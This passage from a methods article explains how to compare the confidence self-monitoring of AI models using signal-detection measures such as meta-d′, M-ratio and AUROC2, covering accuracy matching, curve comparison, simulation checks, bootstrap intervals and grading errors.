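This supports using an ideal observer as the standard for token probabilities on simple visual choices. It does not establish that the curves are normal or equally wide, because all the predictions concern whether confidence rises or falls. On complex visual reasoning, the logit gap still predicted correctness, but the full pattern did not appear. Signal detection theory may therefore describe models less well on the harder tasks, where developers most want to compare them. The study also leaves open whether confidence ratings that a model states in words, as in Servajean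 and Servajean's experiments, behave the same way.

### Matching accuracy instead of correcting for it

Without the M-ratio, a researcher can compare only models that are about equally accurate. Bailo (2026) did this in *System Switch* with small, fast models that choose commands in the video game Doom. The questions offered an average of 7.5 options, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, so this was not a two-choice task. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers.

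Bailo tested nine models without training them for the game. Because AUROC2 depends on accuracy, Bailo compared this measure only among the five models that answered 54% to 60% of the 600 command questions correctly. Bailo drew no conclusion from three sizes of one model, Kev, whose accuracy ranged from 29% to 60%.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 | AUROC2 within one kind of situation | Accuracy, options shuffled | AUROC2, options shuffled |
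|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 0.52 | 49% | 0.72 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 56% | 0.69 |
| Clef-Flash | 54% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 54% | 0.68 |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 0.74 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 38% | 0.52 |

AUROC2 ranges from 0.60 to 0.89 among models of nearly equal accuracy, so skill alone can't explain the spread. But the next column ranks the models in nearly the opposite order. The base version of Laya was right in 98% of the situations that called for fighting and in none that called for leaving the level. Its confidence was high in the first kind of situation and low in the second, but within a single kind, its confidence was no better than chance at picking out wrong answers. Models matched on overall accuracy can still have very different mixtures of easy and hard questions.

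The order of the options also affected the results. The correct answer came first in 41% of the command questions, but Strands Decider chose the first option 65% of the time. When Bailo shuffled the options, Strands Decider's accuracy fell to 38%, which took it out of the matched group. The other four models' accuracy stayed between 49% and 56%, and their AUROC2 scores ranged only from 0.68 to 0.72. Shuffling removed most of the apparent difference in self-monitoring among those four, even though it left the content of the questions unchanged.

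The original AUROC2 did predict whether a model's confidence was useful for choosing which decisions to pass on. Bailo passed each model's least confident 30% of decisions to a slower reasoning model. For the base version of Laya, this raised accuracy from 56% to 75%, which was 15 percentage points better than passing on a random 30%. For Kev 9B and Strands Decider, choosing by confidence was no better than choosing at random. Laya's confidence helped because it was lower in difficult kinds of situation, even though it did not identify individual mistakes. With shuffled options, Laya's advantage over random selection shrank to 7 points.

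### Using meta-d′ to choose a model

Someone deciding which model's answer to accept has no reason to remove the effect of skill. Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, therefore used meta-d′ rather than the skill-adjusted M-ratio to choose between two image classifiers while they were running.

For each image, their program received four numbers: each classifier's confidence in its answer and its meta-d′ over 100 recent images. A contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from experience which option works best in which circumstances, then chose one classifier's answer. The program recalculated meta-d′ every 50 images. After each image, it received feedback on whether the chosen answer was right, which would be unavailable in many real applications.

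Trinh and colleagues tested four pairs of classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. After 1,000 images, each pair's combined answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than those of its better classifier. The gains were larger after 300 images, and one pair's combined answers were slightly worse than its better classifier's after 700. For two pairs of more accurate models tested on 4,000 images, the final gains were 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points.

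These gains are weak evidence that meta-d′ helps. Trinh and colleagues compared the combination with single classifiers, but not with the same bandit using confidence alone, so meta-d′ may have contributed little. With about 1,000 images, a gain of 1.4 points could also be due to chance.

The measure used by Trinh and colleagues is also questionable. Their program recorded only confidence and correctness, which is not enough for the standard meta-d′, and the task had ten possible answers rather than two. One of their classifiers was right 98.7% of the time, so a window of 100 images would contain about one error. A score from that window depends far more on the prior and the confidence rating for that one error than on any stable ability. Trinh and colleagues also describe meta-d′ as independent of task performance, but Rahnev compared easy and hard trials and found that it depends heavily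 on skill. That dependence does no harm when the scores are used to choose between answers, but it would make them misleading as a ranking of how well the classifiers monitor themselves.

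## Designing a fair comparison

Many of the problems described so far are easier to prevent when choosing the questions than to correct afterwards. Psychologists have published advice on how to do this, and most of it applies to AI models with some changes.

### Advice from research on people

Rahnev recommends fairly easy tasks, because ratio scores become unstable when d′ is low, but not tasks so easy that people make almost no mistakes. He advises keeping to one level of difficulty where possible. He asks for at least 100 trials per person when comparing conditions within the same people, and ideally 400 when comparing one person with another. He recommends the M-ratio as the default measure, backed up by others. Guggenmos sets a minimum of 400 trials and suggests aiming for about 80% correct.

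| Advice for studies of people | What changes with AI models |
|---|---|
| Aim for about 80% correct and a d′ above 1 | One set of questions can rarely put two unequal models near 80% |
| Use one level of difficulty | Models differ in which questions they find hard, so compare scores within bands of difficulty too |
| Collect at least 100 trials, preferably 400 | Count wrong answers instead of trials |
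| Do not correct for skill by subtraction | Nothing |
| Use more than one measure | Nothing, but choose the measures before seeing the results |
| Leave out anyone below 60% or above 95% correct | Change the test instead |

Running many trials on an AI model is easy, but the model may make few errors. At 80% accuracy, 400 trials contain 80 wrong answers, and 80 errors is a better target to carry over than 400 trials. A model that is right 92% of the time needs 1,000 questions to make that many errors. Even 80 errors allow only a rough comparison. The model with a d′ of 2 in the earlier table of standard errors made about that many in 500 questions, and two such models would each need about 7,500 questions before a gap of 0.10 between them exceeded its margin of error.

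Rahnev also left out people who gave the same answer or the same rating on more than 85% of trials. His rules removed 58 of 1,091 people, which did the study little harm. Removing one of two AI models would end the comparison, so it makes sense to run a few hundred pilot questions first. If a model gets nearly everything right or gives nearly every answer the same rating in the pilot, the researcher can still change the questions or the scale.

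M-diff is a poor correction for skill, but it can serve as a check. For tasks on which people do very badly, Rahnev suggests looking at both difference scores and uncorrected scores, because skill affects them in opposite directions. Likewise, when AI models differ in skill, AUROC2 tends to favour the more skilled model and M-diff the less skilled one, so if one model leads on both, its lead probably doesn't come from the difference in skill.

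### Matching accuracy

The simplest way to deal with unequal skill is to give the stronger model harder questions until both models are about equally accurate. But the comparison can still be unfair, depending on how the researcher picks those questions.

Suppose a model answers 920 of 1,000 two-choice questions correctly, with no response bias. Its d′ is 2.81, its meta-d′ is 1.97 and its M-ratio is 0.70. To lower its accuracy to 80%, a researcher keeps all 80 questions it got wrong and a random 320 of those it got right. This lowers d′ to 1.68 but leaves meta-d′ and AUROC2 unchanged on average, because the ratings of the remaining right and wrong answers are distributed as before. The M-ratio therefore rises to 1.17, and a model that fell well short of the ideal observer now appears to exceed it. The matching also fails to remove the advantage that the model's original skill gives it on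 AUROC2.

Running the model again on the selected questions does not solve this. Some of the 80 errors were lapses that the model won't repeat, so its accuracy will rise again. The errors it does repeat will come disproportionately from trick questions and faulty answer keys, on which it is likely to be confidently wrong.

The selection rule therefore must not depend on the answers of the models being compared. A researcher can grade difficulty using other models or human judges, or change the material itself, for instance by hiding some words in each sentence.

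Psychologists have a similar problem with staircases, programs that adjust the difficulty during the experiment to hold accuracy steady. Guggenmos gives the example of patients whose concentration fluctuates more than healthy people's. The program would make larger adjustments for the patients, giving them a wider mix of easy and hard trials, which would inflate their scores. Setting the difficulty beforehand avoids part of this, but he notes that this is imprecise and that people keep learning during the experiment. Two AI models matched on accuracy can also face different mixes of difficulty, as Bailo's game-playing models did.

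Maniscalco, Castaneda and colleagues raise two further objections in *The relative psychometric function*. Researchers often call two conditions matched because a test found no significant difference in performance, but such a test can miss a small or noisy difference. The result may also depend on the performance level at which researchers match the conditions. For example, two models might have the same meta-d′ when matched at a d′ of 1 but very different meta-d′ values when matched at a d′ of 2.5.

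### Comparing whole curves

Maniscalco and colleagues propose measuring performance at several levels of difficulty and comparing the resulting curves. Let x be something the researcher controls exactly, such as the share of words left visible in each sentence. One curve, F₁, describes how d′ depends on x, and another, F₂, describes how meta-d′ depends on x. Eliminating x gives the relative psychometric function:

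meta-d′ = F₂(F₁⁻¹(d′))

To find the meta-d′ that corresponds to a given d′, a reader can find the difficulty x at which the model reaches that d′, then look up its meta-d′ at the same x. Fitting a curve directly from d′ to meta-d′ is hard because both contain measurement error. Fitting each measure against x avoids this problem because x contains none.

Two models can be compared only over the range of d′ that both cover. The range starts at the higher of their two lowest values and ends at the lower of their two highest. Dividing the area under each curve by the length of this range gives an average meta-d′ for each model. Here is an invented example with four levels of difficulty:

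| | Hardest | Hard | Easy | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, d′ | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Weaker model, meta-d′ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Stronger model, d′ | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Stronger model, meta-d′ | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

On the easiest questions, the stronger model has an M-ratio of 0.82 and the weaker one 0.68. Their d′ ranges overlap from 1.2 to 2.2. Linear interpolation between the points gives an average meta-d′ over that overlap of 1.13 for the stronger model and 1.14 for the weaker, so the stronger model's apparent lead disappears.

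In this example, averaging hides differences between the models because their curves cross. At a d′ of 1.2 the weaker model has the higher meta-d′ (0.8 against 0.7), and at 2.2 the stronger one does (1.6 against 1.5). Maniscalco and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is the method's main flaw. They suggest fitting the data twice, once with a single curve for both conditions and once with separate curves, and checking which version fits better after allowing for the extra parameters of the separate curves.

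In a test of the method, 21 people judged which side of a screen contained dots drifting downwards together. The displays varied in the proportion of dots moving together (seven levels) and in density (sparse, medium or dense). Denser displays gave a higher meta-d′ at the same d′, mainly when density changed unpredictably from trial to trial. The difference grew with d′, so an experiment that matched d′ at a low level could have missed it. The evidence is moderate, because the dependence on unpredictable density was significant in a comparison of areas (p = 0.026) but not of averages (p = 0.064), and each point was based on only 36 trials per person.

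For AI models, this approach has a practical advantage, since the harder levels produce errors that a strong model would not otherwise make. But it needs a difficulty setting that works in the same way for every model, and trivia questions have none. The shared range may also be narrow or empty. Even equal d′ does not guarantee equal conditions for self-monitoring. A strong model reading damaged sentences and a weak model reading intact ones may both have a d′ of 1.5, but the strong model makes errors because information is missing, while the weak model makes them because it lacks ability. This difference may affect their confidence in different ways.

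### Adjusting for d′

The remaining option is to leave accuracy unequal and add d′ to the statistical analysis as a control variable. Guggenmos recommends this for studies of people, and recommends calculating d′ and the M-ratio from different halves of the data, as he did in his own analysis. For AI models, the halves should contain different questions, not repeated runs of the same ones, and related questions should stay in the same half.

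The adjustment is no use for a handful of models, as explained earlier. It becomes reasonable with a few dozen, though several sizes of one model provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Splitting the data halves the number of errors used to estimate each M-ratio. The adjustment can also remove a real difference, as in the earlier example of a model trained to check its work.

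For two or three models, comparing whole curves is the best choice if the researcher can vary difficulty, and matching on independently graded questions is the next best. Adjustment suits large collections of models. With all three methods, the results still depend on how confidence arises, and a simulation can test this dependence.

### A simulation check

The simulation estimates how large a gap would appear between two models that monitor themselves equally well but differ in everything else the researcher has measured. "Equally well" is undefined until the researcher specifies how confidence arises, so the simulation has to cover several possible mechanisms.

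1. **Describe each model.** Record the number of questions of each kind, d′, the criterion c, and how often the model used each rating. These are the features that can distort the score.
2. **Choose several generative models of confidence.** Include the truncated Gaussian model, under which the M-ratio is unbiased, and at least two that bias it in opposite directions. Otherwise the check assumes the answer.
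3. **Give both AI models the same self-monitoring.** Each generative model has a parameter for the quality of confidence, such as the amount of noise. Use one value for both AI models, and adjust it until their simulated M-ratios have about the same average as the observed ones. Then set the confidence thresholds so that each simulated system uses the scale as often as the real one does.
4. **Simulate the experiment.** Generate as many answers as the real test had, and analyse them with the same program, cut-points and treatment of empty cells. Any bias those choices introduce will then appear in the simulated gaps too.
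5. **Repeat this several thousand times.** Count how often the simulated gap is at least as large as the observed one.

Existing software covers part of this. Fleming's package includes a function that simulates ratings for a chosen d′ and meta-d′. For noise in the report, the Beta distribution in Guggenmos's simulations has the parameters

α = q × (1/σ − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − q) × (1/σ − 2) + 1

where q is the justified confidence and σ sets the noise, up to 0.5 for random ratings.

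Human data can suggest other candidates. Shekhar (2023) fitted a range of models to three large perceptual experiments. A model whose confidence noise depends on signal strength fitted best in two of them. Combining it with a model that also uses stimulus visibility gave a better fit still in all three. Nobody has shown that language models work this way, so a researcher should also drop any candidate that doesn't reproduce the observed table of ratings.

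Step 3 tunes different generative models to the same scores, as *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence* did. That study adjusted one of two quite different models of human decision-making until its average d′ and meta-d′ matched the other's, at about 1.13 and 0.81, so any remaining difference between the models could not come from skill or overall metacognitive sensitivity.

### A worked example

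Two invented models answer the same 1,000 two-choice questions, 500 of each kind, without response bias, and rate their confidence as high or low.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 92% |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 80 |
| d′ | 1.05 | 2.81 |
| Answers rated high | 40% | 82% |
| Observed M-ratio | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The stronger model leads by 0.20. The next table shows the results expected if the two AI models monitor themselves equally well, under three of the generative models described earlier. Under the truncated Gaussian, both AI models have a true M-ratio of 0.70. The noisy report has the same amount of noise as before, and in the sharper-evidence case the noise added to confidence has the same absolute size for both AI models.

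These figures are illustrative. The M-ratios come from numerical integration and the percentages from a normal approximation, not from simulated trials.

| Generative model | Expected M-ratio, weaker | Expected M-ratio, stronger | Chance of a lead of 0.20 or more for the stronger, 1,000 questions | Same, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated Gaussian | 0.70 | 0.70 | 12% | under 0.1% |
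| Noisy report | 0.62 | 0.74 | 32% | 7% |
| Sharper evidence | 0.85 | 0.54 | under 1% | under 0.1% |

With 1,000 questions, the lead is weak evidence even under the truncated Gaussian model, where the M-ratio has no bias. A researcher who had not predicted which model would lead should count gaps in both directions, which doubles the figure from 12% to 24%.

With 10,000 questions, chance no longer explains the lead under the truncated Gaussian model. Under the noisy-report model, two systems with equal self-monitoring would still produce it about 7% of the time, because more than half of the lead comes from the measure itself. Under the sharper-evidence model, the M-ratio greatly understates the stronger system's self-monitoring, so its true advantage is larger than the measured lead. The conclusion therefore depends on the source of the noise. If the systems stated their confidence as a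 number, noise in the report is quite plausible, and I would not rank them on this evidence.

M-diff, which is biased in the opposite direction, also gives reason for caution. It is −0.42 for the weaker model and −0.56 for the stronger, so the stronger model does not lead on this measure.

### Intervals and negligible differences

The simulation tests whether equal models could produce the gap, and a separate bootstrap estimates how precisely the gap has been measured. The program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates both M-ratios and their difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval.

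When both models answered the same questions, the bootstrap should draw their answers to each question together. Drawing separately for each model would ignore that a batch of easy questions affects both. Rewordings of one question should also be drawn as a group. Each bootstrap round should repeat the whole analysis, as Cacioli did in 2,000 rounds for each of his scores. The bootstrap is unreliable with only a handful of errors, since it can only resample those few.

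A difference may be trivial even if its interval excludes zero, so Servajean and Servajean set a margin of 0.05 on the logarithm of the M-ratio. In the worked example, the difference in logarithms is 0.29. With 1,000 questions, its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.80, which is inconclusive. With 10,000 questions, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.45, entirely outside the margin, so the difference would count as practically significant.

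Yet the noisy-report model can produce the same difference between models that monitor themselves equally well. A narrow margin protects against trivial differences but not against bias in the measure. When models differ greatly in skill, the margin should be at least as wide as the gaps that the simulation produces between equal self-monitors. In the example, those gaps run from −0.31 to 0.12 on the ordinary scale, so a lead of 0.20 for the stronger model is only slightly outside that range.

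### Checking the marking

All of these calculations assume that the marks are correct, but marking errors can be large. In his third version, from July 2026, Cacioli compared his marking program with 1,200 human judgements and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because of the bias against wordy replies described earlier.

He added a rule that accepts an answer if it contains a listed name as an unbroken run of words. Agreement with human judgments rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and people who checked a further 630 answers found a false-acceptance rate of 1.4%. Mistral's measured accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points. The perfect inverse correlation between accuracy and self-monitoring weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. His intervals and preregistration had not protected against the marking errors, because every resample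 reused the same faulty marks. He considers the new values better than the old ones but not final.

A human reviewer should check the marking of each model's answers separately, without seeing the model's name or its confidence. The check should include answers marked right and answers marked wrong. If the rate of marking errors differs between models, the researcher needs to fix the marker before calculating anything else. Answers to two-choice tasks are easy to read, but the answer key can still be wrong, so it is also worth rereading the questions that all the models got wrong with high confidence.

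### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is each model's full table of counts, by kind of question, answer and rating. Other researchers can recalculate most of the measures from it. A complete account would also include:

- how the researcher chose the questions, how many there were of each kind, and which ones are related
- the exact model versions, prompts, temperature and rating scale, and whether the answer and rating came in the same reply
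- whether confidence was a stated number or a token probability, and how many replies had no usable rating
- accuracy, d′, c and the number of wrong answers for each model
- meta-d′, the M-ratio, AUROC2 and at least one other skill-corrected measure, with intervals
- the fitting program, its rule for the ideal observer's criterion, the cut-points between ratings, and the treatment of empty cells and extreme ratios
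- scores within each band of difficulty
- the marker's error rate for each model
- the generative models in the simulation, their settings and the gaps they produced
- the margin for negligible differences, and every measure tried, including those that showed nothing

### When not to rank

Some comparisons cannot support a ranking by efficiency. Open-ended questions provide no two-choice d′ with which to correct for skill. The efficiency ratio is unstable for a model near chance, and a perfect score leaves no data on how the model rates its mistakes. If one model's confidence is a stated number and the other's is a token probability, the difference in their efficiency may come from how confidence was measured. If the models' ranges of d′ do not overlap at any difficulty, every comparison relies on an assumption about how self-monitoring changes with skill.

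Sometimes the researcher learns only after the analysis that the data do not support a ranking. The order may reverse when the prompt, cut-point or measure changes. The marker may have graded the models by different standards. Or a generative model that fits the ratings may often produce the observed gap even when the AI models are equally good at self-monitoring. The researcher can still publish each model's accuracy and AUROC2, along with how many answers a user could keep at a required level of accuracy, and leave open which model monitors itself more efficiently.
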